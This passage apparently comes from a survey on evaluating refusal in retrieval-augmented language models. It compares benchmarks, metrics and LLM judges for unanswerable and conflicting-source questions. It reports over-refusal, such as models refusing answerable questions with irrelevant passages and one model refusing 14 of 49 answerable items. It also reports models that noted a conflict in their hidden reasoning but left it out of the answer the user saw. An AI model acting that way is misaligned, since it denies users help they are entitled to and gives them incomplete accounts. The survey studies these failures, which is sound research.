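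Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used passages that were harder to recognise as useless. To estimate what each model knew, they asked it every question many times without context. They labelled a question "should answer" if the model was right often enough, and "should refuse" otherwise. They then added ten passages that resembled the question in meaning and wording but didn't contain the answer.

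Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it should have answered. With the ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them, and its refusal precision was 50.5%. These rates imply that it also refused about 37% of the questions it didn't know, so its refusals were almost unrelated to its knowledge. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it refused no questions, and 86.3% of its responses were correct.

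The irrelevant passages damaged the model's answers even more than its refusals. Of the questions it should have answered, it got half wrong and only about one in seven right, and it refused the rest. It is harder to say which of these refusals were false, because the label "should answer" comes from the model's performance *without* the passages. If the model had been forced to answer with the passages in the prompt, it would probably have got many of the refused questions wrong. Refusing may have been better than answering from that prompt, though worse than ignoring the passages.

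Training a model to refuse what it doesn't know can also increase its false refusals. Zhou and colleagues tried R-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. With ten irrelevant passages, the retrained model's refusal rate was 71.7%, about twice the original model's. But its false refusal rate also nearly doubled, to 67.8%, and precision barely changed, at 52.1%. If the test had contained only questions the model didn't know, R-tuning would have looked like a clear success.

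Retrieval doesn't always cause false refusals. In the Minecraft experiments, average refusal recall rose from 17.1% without passages to 56.4% with them, while the share of answerable questions that models attempted rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. These results probably differ from those of Zhou and colleagues because this retriever usually found the right passage, whereas they deliberately withheld it. If a model refuses whenever its passages are unhelpful, it will do little harm with a good retriever but much more as the retriever gets worse.

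### Answering from the context or from memory

Answering only from the context makes sense when users need to know what their documents contain. Chen and colleagues give the example of legal practice, where a model should abstain if the case materials are incomplete. If it answers from memory instead, the lawyer may never learn that a document is missing, even if the answer is right.

Answers from memory are also often wrong. Without passages, the models that Thakur and colleagues tested averaged 24.3% accuracy on the answerable Minecraft questions, compared with 68.5% with passages. Models may also deny that something exists when it is missing from their memory. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the item did not appear on the wiki until July 2025, and the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Qwen3 32B answered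 that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide no points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct refusal, because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist.

For a general assistant, however, refusing to name Kaepernick's team because a search went badly is unhelpful. Fasolino's model was less accurate with ordinary retrieved passages (77.6%) than with none (83.7%), though the instructions again differed between the two conditions. When a model already knows the answers, a strict rule to use only the context means that retrieval can lower its accuracy but is unlikely to raise it much.

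The memory policy needs a way to tell when memory is good enough. Zhou and colleagues tried checking the model's uncertainty without passages, then how much the passages changed it, before deciding whether to refuse. With ten irrelevant passages, this cut the original model's false refusal rate to 28.2%, from 77.0% under a simpler rule that refused whenever uncertainty passed a threshold. Overall accuracy, which counts correct answers and proper refusals, rose from 43.7% to 52.3%, but nearly half of the responses were still wrong answers or misplaced refusals.

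A model could also state that the documents don't contain the answer and then give one from memory, labeled as such. This would suit both the lawyer and the casual user if they read the whole response. But it is awkward to grade because it is only a partial abstention.

The choice of policy affects how much work labelling takes. If only the context counts, people can label each item once and use that label for every model. If memory counts too, the labels differ between models, and Zhou and colleagues had to sample 16 answers per question to find out what each model could answer from memory. Thakur and colleagues avoid this by asking about facts from a game that are too recent to be in the models' training data, so "refuse" is the right label under both policies. Newer models will eventually be trained on those facts, but the researchers can generate new questions from later additions to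 the game.

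## What counts as a correct response to contradictory sources

"Refuse" is a fair label when a text lacks the answer and the prompt forbids any other source, but the right label is harder to agree on when two texts give different answers. In FaithEval's *Life of Pi* item, the tiger is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. A benchmark could treat at least four responses as correct.

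### Four candidate responses

A model can report the conflict by answering, "The documents disagree about the tiger's name." FaithEval counts this as the correct response. It warns the reader that one of the documents may be wrong, but the reader still doesn't know the name. FaithEval accepts the single word "conflict", which leaves out the two names.

A model can also refuse by saying, "I can't determine the tiger's name from these documents." This makes sense when a program will use the answer. If a database field holds only one name, leaving it blank is safer than picking a name at random. RefusalBench treats contradiction as one of its reasons to refuse. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, argue against refusing whenever sources disagree. They consider such refusals no better than confident wrong answers, because a model can often limit its answer to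 what the sources support.

A third option is to present every supported answer with its source: "One document names the tiger Richard Parker, and the other names it William Shakespeare." This gives readers what they need to check the answer, and it works best when both answers are right. In the novel, the hunter who caught the tiger called it Thirsty, but a clerk swapped the tiger's name with the hunter's, Richard Parker. If a document called the tiger Thirsty, a response with both names would be better than one with a single name. But William Shakespeare is false, and listing it beside Richard Parker makes the two look equally good.

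Finally, a model can choose the more credible or more recent source and respond "Richard Parker". This is the most useful response if the choice is right, but the model needs a reason for its choice. A publisher's page is more credible than an anonymous quiz. A recent page is better than an old one for a number that changes over time, though not for a name in a published novel. FaithEval's two documents are nearly identical apart from the answer, so a model would have to choose from memory, but the prompt restricts it to the context.

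Researchers have often decided in advance what counts as a correct response. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, point out that some earlier researchers prompted models to highlight the conflict, others assumed a single correct answer, and others looked for the most up-to-date one. Each approach suited the questions in its study, but no one knows beforehand which kind of question a search system will get.

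### Labels that depend on the type of conflict

Cattan and colleagues instead choose the label according to why the sources disagree. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with web search results, and each question belongs to one of five types. Mishra and colleagues use the same types in a benchmark of 736 examples.

| Type | Example question | Expected response | Items in Cattan and colleagues | Items in Mishra and colleagues |
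|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 | 211 |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the compatible answers | 115 | 221 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Are humans fundamentally good or evil? | Present the views neutrally | 115 | 109 |
| Outdated information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Give the most recent answer | 62 | 158 |
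| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Answer from the reliable sources | 5 | 37 |

The question alone isn't enough to identify the type of disagreement between sources. Cattan and colleagues searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and found short excerpts with dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full pages showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history, so they were complementary information, not a contradiction. FaithEval's question about free computers probably belongs to this type too, so the expected response would name both Wake Forest University and Harvard instead of reporting a conflict.

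Because of such cases, the annotators worked from long passages, with an average of 9.2 search results per question. Two annotators labelled each question independently, then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

The tiger item fits the misinformation type, since one of its documents contains a false name. Cattan and colleagues list FaithEval among the datasets that simulate misinformation by altering texts. Under their rules, the model should disregard the false document and answer "Richard Parker", but FaithEval marks that answer wrong. The two labels suit different settings, since a model tested on CONFLICTS is given each page's address, title and often its date, which can help it decide which page to rely on.

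The search results for the 458 questions contained only five cases of real misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines filter most of it out. The questions came from datasets chosen for their conflicts, so the counts don't measure how common each type is in ordinary searches. Still, they suggest that the conflict in the tiger item, a true document beside a false copy, is unusual in practice.

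Cattan and colleagues grade responses in three ways. For all 458 questions, they check whether the search results support each factual sentence. For the 228 questions with a single correct answer, which belong to the no-conflict, outdated and misinformation types, they also check whether the response contains that answer. An LLM judge decides whether the response follows the expected behaviour for the question's type. On a sample of 100 examples, the judge's accuracy against human judgements was 89%.

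The three grades can differ for the same response. One response to the *Prison Break* question gave the correct date, April 4, 2017, and then added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017". It contained the right answer, and each date had a source, but it failed on behaviour because it also presented the false date as fact.

When Cattan and colleagues used an ordinary prompt, models included the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time but followed the expected behaviour only 59% to 68% of the time. Telling the models which type of conflict they faced raised the second figure by an average of 24 points. So the models could produce the right kind of response but often didn't recognise when to use it.

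Conflicting opinions were the hardest type. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning followed the expected behaviour on only 36.2% of these questions, usually because it gave only one view or heavily favoured one. On questions with no conflict, it often expressed unwarranted doubt. When the model first had to predict the question's type, its score on conflicting opinions doubled to 73.3%, but its score on questions without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

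### Using each measure only where it applies

Mishra and colleagues add refusals to this scheme. Of their 736 examples, 608 are answerable and 128 should be refused. The refusal examples come from Trust-Align, an earlier project on training models to cite sources and to refuse when the documents don't contain enough information to answer.

In this benchmark, a conflict between sources is never by itself a reason to refuse. Of the 109 examples with conflicting opinions, 96 are answerable, and for those the model should set out the opposing views. The model should refuse the other 13 because the documents don't contain enough evidence. Each example therefore has two behaviour labels, one for whether to answer and one for how to handle the conflict.

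Four measures cover different parts of the benchmark:

| Measure | What it checks | Examples it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Refusal | Whether the model refused when it should have | All 736 |
| Behaviour Adherence | Whether the response suits the type of conflict | All except correct refusals |
| Factual Grounding | Whether each claim has support and a citation to it | All except correct refusals |
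| Single-Truth Recall | Whether the model adopts the correct answer as its own conclusion | 487 |

Grounded Refusal needs only the answer-or-refuse label, so it covers every example and requires no LLM judge. Mishra and colleagues report it as the F1 score for refusals. The mix of examples makes this a stricter test than an even split between the two labels would be. A model that refused everything would have a precision of 128/736, or 17.4%, and an F1 of about 0.30, compared with 0.67 on an even split. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because a model that never refused would still make the right decision on 82.6% of the examples.

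The best untrained model scored 0.429. After Mishra and colleagues trained four models to assess each document and name the type of conflict before answering, every model scored at least 0.826. Part of this gain could come from models learning to recognise the style of Trust-Align documents instead of judging the evidence. All the refusal examples come from Trust-Align and none of the answerable ones do, and the training data also included Trust-Align refusals. Some evidence against this is that when the trained models wrongly refused answerable questions, they mostly did so where fewer documents supported an answer.

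Behaviour Adherence and Factual Grounding exclude correct refusals because these contain no answer to assess. They include wrong refusals, so a model can't raise its grounding score by refusing hard questions. For Factual Grounding, a program extracts up to eight claims from a response. A claim counts only if the response cites a document that supports it. A response's score is the share of its claims that count, and the final score is the average over responses.

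Leaving out correct refusals means that models are scored on different sets of examples. A model that refuses all 128 unanswerable questions is scored on 608 examples, and one that never refuses is scored on 736. Suppose both score 0.80 on the answerable questions, and the second scores 0.20 on the questions it should have refused. Overall grounding would be 0.80 for the first model and about 0.70 for the second, even though they did equally well on the answerable questions. The lower score partly repeats what Grounded Refusal already measures.

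**Single-Truth Recall** can only be computed on examples whose answer key gives one correct conclusion. This excludes the 128 refusal examples, the 96 answerable examples with conflicting opinions, and another 25 answerable examples with no recorded answer. Every model is scored on the remaining 487 examples, and a refusal gets no credit.

The model must assert the correct answer, not just quote it or attribute it to a source. For the tiger question, "one document names it Richard Parker, and the other names it William Shakespeare" would fail. Failing this response is reasonable if the conflict comes from misinformation, but it would be unfair on a disputed question, so the measure excludes such questions.

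Of the 487 examples, 156 contain complementary information, which by definition can have several correct answers. Cattan and colleagues exclude this type from their measure of correct answers. Mishra and colleagues' formula gives full credit for asserting any one of the listed answers. A model that names the biggest airport by land area and ignores passenger numbers could therefore score full marks, and only Behaviour Adherence could penalise the omission.

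Behaviour Adherence is also the least reliable of the four. Three LLM judges vote on it, and Mishra and colleagues compared their verdicts with human reviews using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for Factual Grounding and 0.79 for Single-Truth Recall but only 0.41 for Behaviour Adherence, falling to 0.15 on misinformation. Human reviewers agreed with one another more closely, with a kappa of 0.67, so the task is difficult but the LLM judges add errors of their own.

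The two benchmarks share the five types but also differ in the behaviours they expect. For misinformation, Cattan and colleagues want a clear answer from reliable sources, and they accept a response to the *Prison Break* question that doesn't mention the false date. Mishra and colleagues want the model to reject or correct the false claim and briefly explain why it is wrong. The next table applies these rules to the tiger question, treating it as misinformation in both benchmarks.

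| Response | FaithEval | Cattan and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conflict" | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I can't determine the name" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both names, each with its source | Wrong unless it contains a listed phrase such as "conflict" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Richard Parker" | Wrong | Correct | Incomplete |
| "Richard Parker", with an explanation of why the other name is false | Wrong unless it contains a listed phrase | Probably correct | Correct |

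No response in the table is certain to pass all three benchmarks, so a model's score on contradictory sources depends heavily on which benchmark's rules it happens to follow.

### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) grades responses without deciding which answer is correct or classifying the conflict. A language model splits the response into short factual claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

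Two scores follow from these labels:

- **ConflictScore-Count (CS-C)** is the number of conflicting claims divided by the number of all claims.
- **ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R)** measures how strong the contradiction is. If *s* documents support a claim and *r* documents contradict it, the claim's ratio is *r* / (*s* + *r*). CS-R is the average of these ratios over all the claims.

Lower scores are better on both metrics. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, four of six claims are conflicting, so CS-C is 0.67, and the six ratios average 0.38. If each claim needed support from only one document, that response would get a perfect score.

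A response can avoid a penalty by acknowledging the disagreement, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. The scores for the tiger question would be roughly as follows:

| Response | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "The tiger is Richard Parker." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The tiger is William Shakespeare." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The documents name the tiger either Richard Parker or William Shakespeare." | 0 | 0 |
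| "The tiger is Tony." | 0 | 1 |
| "I can't answer." | No claims to score | No claims to score |

The true and false names get the same score because all documents count equally. CS-C also gives the invented name Tony a perfect 0, because a claim that no document supports doesn't count as conflicting, though CS-R detects this error. Neither formula gives a value for a refusal, because a refusal contains no factual claims. If a researcher scored refusals as 0, a model that always refused would get the best possible score, so refusals need a separate measure from ConflictScore.

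Liu and colleagues tested the conflict labels on 2,293 claims from existing datasets, including 1,280 with conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, precision was 0.98, recall was 0.90 and F1 was 0.94. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the source datasets.

These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. In four of the five source datasets, the examples without a conflict consist of a claim, one supporting document and two random documents about other questions, which are easy to dismiss as irrelevant. In the dataset built from real web pages on controversial questions, Gemini correctly recognised that there was no conflict 84% of the time, compared with 98% overall. The test also measures only whether the method finds conflicts, not whether people prefer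 the responses with lower scores.

More detailed instructions barely changed the scores. Liu and colleagues had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C, where lower is better, was 0.513 with a plain prompt and 0.502 with detailed rules about hedging, naming sources and noting conflicts. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse under the detailed rules, going from 0.539 to 0.558.

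The models may have ignored the rules, but the method could also have penalised them for obeying. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, splitting it into claims can produce two statements that each take one side. Both then count as conflicting, although the report as a whole is balanced. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened, which would mean that ConflictScore can penalise the third candidate response, presenting every answer with its source.

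ConflictScore has been more directly useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ten web pages per question. They then told each model which of its claims were conflicting and asked it to answer again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

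One model changed a right answer to a wrong one about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The correct option was that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. Counting documents favours the majority answer even when it is wrong.

### How reliably models identify the type

When a label depends on the type of conflict, misidentifying the type can make the label wrong. If someone misclassifies the tiger question as a conflict of opinions, a response that treats William Shakespeare as a legitimate alternative counts as correct, and "Richard Parker" counts as one-sided.

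*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identify the type of conflict on 406 of the CONFLICTS questions. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was correct on 70.0%. Eleven decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored 60.7% when Khatri and colleagues reran it on all 458 questions, possibly because the hosted model or the details of the prompt had changed.

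Misinformation was the hardest type to identify, but the 406 questions included only four cases of it. Khatri and colleagues made more by taking 96 questions without a conflict and rewriting one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets of results as misinformation and 28.1% as having no conflict. It labelled 3.1% of the original sets as misinformation. The altered sets resemble FaithEval's inconsistent items, but the false document is easier to miss because it is one of about nine instead of one of two.

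Shuffling the documents also changed the predicted type for 5.4% to 42.1% of the questions, depending on the decision model, and for 9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this is ordinary variation, since Gemini changed 3.4% of its predictions on identical input. Removing publication dates did not measurably change accuracy, even though outdated information is one of the types. The models seem to identify old pages from their content.

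People find the types easier to tell apart, though not easy. When two reviewers checked each of Mishra and colleagues' 943 training and validation examples, they agreed on the type for 83.5%. Agreement on the benchmark itself was 94.8%, but this is weaker evidence because the second reviewer could see the first one's decision.

It is unclear how much a better guess at the type improves the final response. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions with and without a predicted type. With the predicted type, the share of responses with the expected behaviour rose from 87.9% to 91.6% when scored by one LLM judge, but fell from 91.1% to 89.7% when scored by another, a small decline that could be chance. Giving the model the correct type improved its score with both judges. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. Cattan and colleagues had reported only 65.7% for the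 same model without a type, and Khatri and colleagues attribute their own higher scores to a more generous judge.

### Choosing a side without disclosing the conflict

A response that chooses the right source can still leave the reader unaware that another source disagreed. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied the related case where a single document contradicts what the model already knows. In the tiger example, this would mean giving only the document about William Shakespeare to a model that remembers Richard Parker.

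The study used multiple-choice questions that all five tested models could reliably answer from memory, and paired each question with a document that supported a wrong option. The questions came from two existing benchmarks, one of them FaithEval, and from a new set on psychology, economics and health. Each model had to justify its answer in two to four sentences and then give the answer's letter. An LLM judge checked whether the justification mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's knowledge.

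Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims Luo and colleagues consider easier to resist because they are so plainly false. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their original answer. This correlation doesn't show that prompting a model to mention conflicts would make it more accurate.

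The most common failure was to give the false answer without indicating any problem. Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes mentioned the conflict but still gave the false answer. Scoring against an answer key counts both responses as equally wrong, although the second warns the reader.

Some models also noted the conflict in their reasoning and then left it out of the justification. Gemini and the two open-weight models did this often. Chat products commonly hide the reasoning, so many users would never see the warning. A grader that reads the reasoning as well as the final response would give these models credit for a disclosure that the user didn't receive.

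When Luo and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often completed the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. On these tasks, a benchmark would favour Claude Sonnet 5 if the correct response were to refuse, and GPT-5.4 if it were to complete the task and correct the error.

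## Pooling answerable and unanswerable questions

The simplest way to detect over-refusal is to pool questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse, then compute refusal precision, recall and F1 on the whole set.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of questions about short passages, and in its first version every passage contained the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer. Crowd workers wrote them to look like the answerable ones, because earlier datasets had used automatically generated questions that were easy to spot. For example, one passage lists events at the University of Chicago, including a scavenger hunt in May and a festival in January, and the unanswerable question is what the university holds every February.

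SQuAD 2.0 scores each question from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For an unanswerable question, a refusal scores 1 and any answer scores 0. For an answerable question, a refusal scores 0, and an answer scores according to how many words it shares with the answer key. This word-overlap score is also called F1, but it differs from refusal F1. If the key is "Richard Parker" and the system answers "Parker", the answer's only word is in the key (precision 1), but the answer contains only half of the key's words (recall 0.5), so its F1 is 0.67.

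One strong system scored 86% on the original SQuAD and 66% on SQuAD 2.0. The second figure doesn't show whether the system answered too many questions or refused too many. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that never refuses and answers every answerable question correctly.

### What AbstentionBench contains

*AbstentionBench* pools 20 datasets with a total of more than 35,000 questions. Its researchers, at Meta, started from a shortlist of 82 datasets and kept those in which a refusal is the right response to at least some questions. They sorted the questions to be refused into six scenarios:

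| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | What audience score does the latest season of a television series have? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in science? |
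| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

Underspecified context is the scenario closest to FaithEval's unanswerable items, and 12 of the 20 datasets contribute to it. Some of these, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue (questions that require several steps) and QASPER (questions about computer science papers), supply a text that is related to the question but lacks the answer. Others leave out the information needed to answer. For three mathematics and science datasets, the researchers copied each problem and deleted everything before the final question. They also deleted the patient's details from copies of the questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. The benchmark has no scenario for texts that contradict each other.

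Each item has a yes-or-no label for whether the model should abstain. This label usually follows from the source dataset's categories. Most datasets also have answer keys for the questions the model should answer.

The benchmark's broad definition of abstention includes asking for clarification, adding a caveat to an answer and correcting a false premise. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention. FaithEval's strict keyword rule would reject all of these responses unless they contained the expected word.

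The researchers measured precision, recall and F1 but focused on recall because precision was high on most datasets. They add that F1 ranks the models in mostly the same order as recall, which is expected when precision is close to 1.

Average recall for the 20 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest, followed by GPT-4o with 0.69. Size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. The type of question mattered much more. Models were nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events, and close to zero on MediQ.

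The most discussed result is that two models trained to reason at length had lower recall than the models they were made from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1 32B. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drops were about 30% and 39%.

One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, but the text with the necessary measurements was missing. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the ladder's length was not given. It tried various lengths, then chose one of the four options as its final answer. Allowing s1.1 more reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable problems but generally did not improve its recall and sometimes lowered it. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend. On unanswerable science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low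 effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

### How the judge's errors affect small differences

Refusals can take many forms, so *AbstentionBench* uses an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to recognise them. Three researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, using half to improve the judge and half to test it. In the test, the judge agreed with their labels 88% of the time, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. GPT-4o had similar agreement (89%) but missed more refusals, so the researchers chose the smaller, cheaper Llama model.

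These three figures imply that about 59 of the 150 test responses were refusals. The judge correctly labelled 49 of them, missed 10, and wrongly labelled 8 of the 91 other responses as refusals. If it made errors at the same rates throughout the benchmark, a model with a true refusal recall of *r* would have a measured recall of about 0.83*r* + 0.09(1 − *r*). Two models with true recalls of 0.70 and 0.60 would have measured recalls of about 0.61 and 0.53. The difference between them would shrink from 10 points to about 7, but they would still be ranked correctly.

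The ranking may be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both refuse 70% of the questions they should, but one refuses bluntly and the other hedges. If the judge correctly labels 88% of the blunt refusals and 78% of the hedged ones, the measured recalls are 0.64 and 0.57. Testing more questions would not remove this gap. The recalls of GPT-4o (0.69), Llama 3.1 405B (0.68), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.67) and o1 (0.66) are therefore too close to rank.

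The drops of 20 and 28 points after reasoning training are much harder to attribute to the judge. But the researchers tested the judge only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which was trained to reason at length, and only on the general datasets, not the mathematics and science ones.

The judge's prompt also includes the item's own label, with a warning that it may be noisy. This may make the judge more likely to classify a response as a refusal when the label calls for one, which would raise both recall and precision. The reported precision of nearly 1 is consistent with this. If the judge mistook 9% of ordinary answers for refusals throughout, a model with a true recall of 0.70 and no false refusals would have a measured precision of about 0.87 on a balanced dataset. Alternatively, the hand-labelled sample may have been harder than usual, since the researchers selected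 it to include cases in which an early version of the judge disagreed with the item's label. Testing the same judge without the label in its prompt would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Results from 2026

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses AbstentionBench to test a new way of training models to refuse. An earlier method, TruthRL, rewards a correct answer with +1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so a model gains from refusing if its chance of being right is below 50%. TIAR also adjusts the training signal for refusing according to how often the model's attempts at the question succeed during training, adding 0.5 if a quarter are right and subtracting 0.5 if three quarters are right.

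With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher refusal F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets and parts of datasets. Coin flips would produce 17 or more wins about a third of the time. Each method had only one training run, and the same model assigned the rewards in training and graded the test, so a trained model could have learned to write refusals that this judge recognises. The results are too weak to show that TIAR refuses better than TruthRL.

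The study also tested three large commercial models on one dataset for each scenario. The next table gives the results for BBQ, a dataset about stereotypes that contains the question about Betty and James. The text establishes which person the question is about in the answerable items but not in the unanswerable ones. The first three columns of figures come from Pan, Zhao and colleagues. The false refusal rates are calculated from those figures, assuming the test used 51 unanswerable and 49 answerable questions, which fits all the percentages.

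| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | False refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR | 96.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recall, but it refused 14 of the 49 questions it should have answered, whereas Gemini 3 refused one. Three of the four models have precision well below 1, so recall alone is no longer an adequate summary. Gemini 3 has the highest F1. The other three models have nearly the same F1 as each other, even though GPT-5.2 had fewer than half as many false refusals as Claude and answered eight questions it should have refused, while Claude answered none of those.

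All of these percentages rest on small samples. On a set of controversial questions, Gemini 3 had a refusal F1 of 100% but an accuracy of 50%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to severe over-refusal, but an F1 of 100% means that Gemini refused no answerable questions. The figures fit a sample with 14 questions to refuse and four to answer, in which case Gemini answered two of the four wrongly.

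Labels can also go out of date. The AbstentionBench researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of the FreshQA dataset. If the answer to a question had changed, they labelled it "should abstain", because no model in their study could have learned the new answer. On these questions, Gemini 3 had a recall of 19.6% and GPT-5.2 a recall of 35.7%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's result to overconfidence. But both models were released about a year after the December version, and their training data may well include the new answers. If so, many of the answers counted as missed refusals are correct.

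### How the mixing ratio can decide the ranking

Refusal F1 depends on how many answerable questions the test contains for each unanswerable one. If this ratio is *k*, the recall is *R* and the false refusal rate is *f*, then

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *kf*).

The researcher chooses *k* when building the test. A larger *k* lowers the F1 of every model that makes false refusals, and lowers it most for models that make many.

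Model A from the earlier example refuses 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, and model B refuses everything. With 100 unanswerable questions in the test, their scores are:

| Answerable questions | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

B wins with 20 answerable questions and loses heavily with 300. The two tie at 80. Neither model's recall or false refusal rate changes.

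The same thing can happen with real models. *Stick to What You Know*, the August 2026 comparison of training methods, uses UnknownBench, a benchmark with three parts of more than 4,000 questions each. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on false premises, those in NEC (Non-Existing Concepts) are about things with invented names, and those in RefuNQ are ordinary questions with a noun replaced by an invented concept. In each part, the researchers randomly discarded questions from the larger group until there were as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. This makes scores comparable between the three parts, but the one-to-one ratio is still a choice that affects the ranking.

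On FalseQA, the Recall Rewrite method had an F1 of 68.7%, compared with 67.4% for standard training. Its recall was higher (64.1% compared with 56.6%), but the published scores imply that its false refusal rate was also higher, at about 22% compared with 11%. With two answerable questions for each unanswerable one, standard training would have had the higher F1, at about 63% compared with 61%. The two methods would have the same F1 at a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1. On the other two parts, Recall Rewrite would have the higher F1 up to a ratio of nearly 6 to 1.

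Five of the six training methods had a lower F1 on both NEC and RefuNQ than the 66.7% model B gets on balanced groups. The sixth, Recall Rewrite, scored higher on RefuNQ, at 69.9%, but refused about 47% of the answerable questions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, and none scored as high as a model that always refuses. The benchmark has 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question appears once with the correct answer among the options and once without it, and both versions let the model abstain. ChatGPT Astra had the best F1, 0.618. It abstained on 74.1% of the questions without a correct option, but also on 63.0% of those with one.

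Two features of this benchmark complicate comparison with others. Wilcox and colleagues define recall differently, so that wrong answers to answerable questions also reduce it. Under this definition, a model that always refused would still have an F1 of 0.67. The label "should answer" is also disputable, because the models received no text and may not have known the findings, which would be a good reason to abstain even when the correct option was there. When ChatGPT Astra chose an answer, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% to 38% for the other models, so at least some of its caution was useful.

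The best ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a company's search assistant receives 1,000 questions, and its documents lack the answer to 50 of them. If the assistant correctly refuses 30 of the 50 and wrongly refuses 95 of the other 950, its precision is only 24%. That figure is useful to the company, but a test with equal numbers of each type would give a precision of 86% instead. Recall and the false refusal rate don't depend on the ratio, so researchers should report both. Readers can then calculate precision and F1 for the mix of questions they expect.

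### Generating unanswerable requests for a document collection

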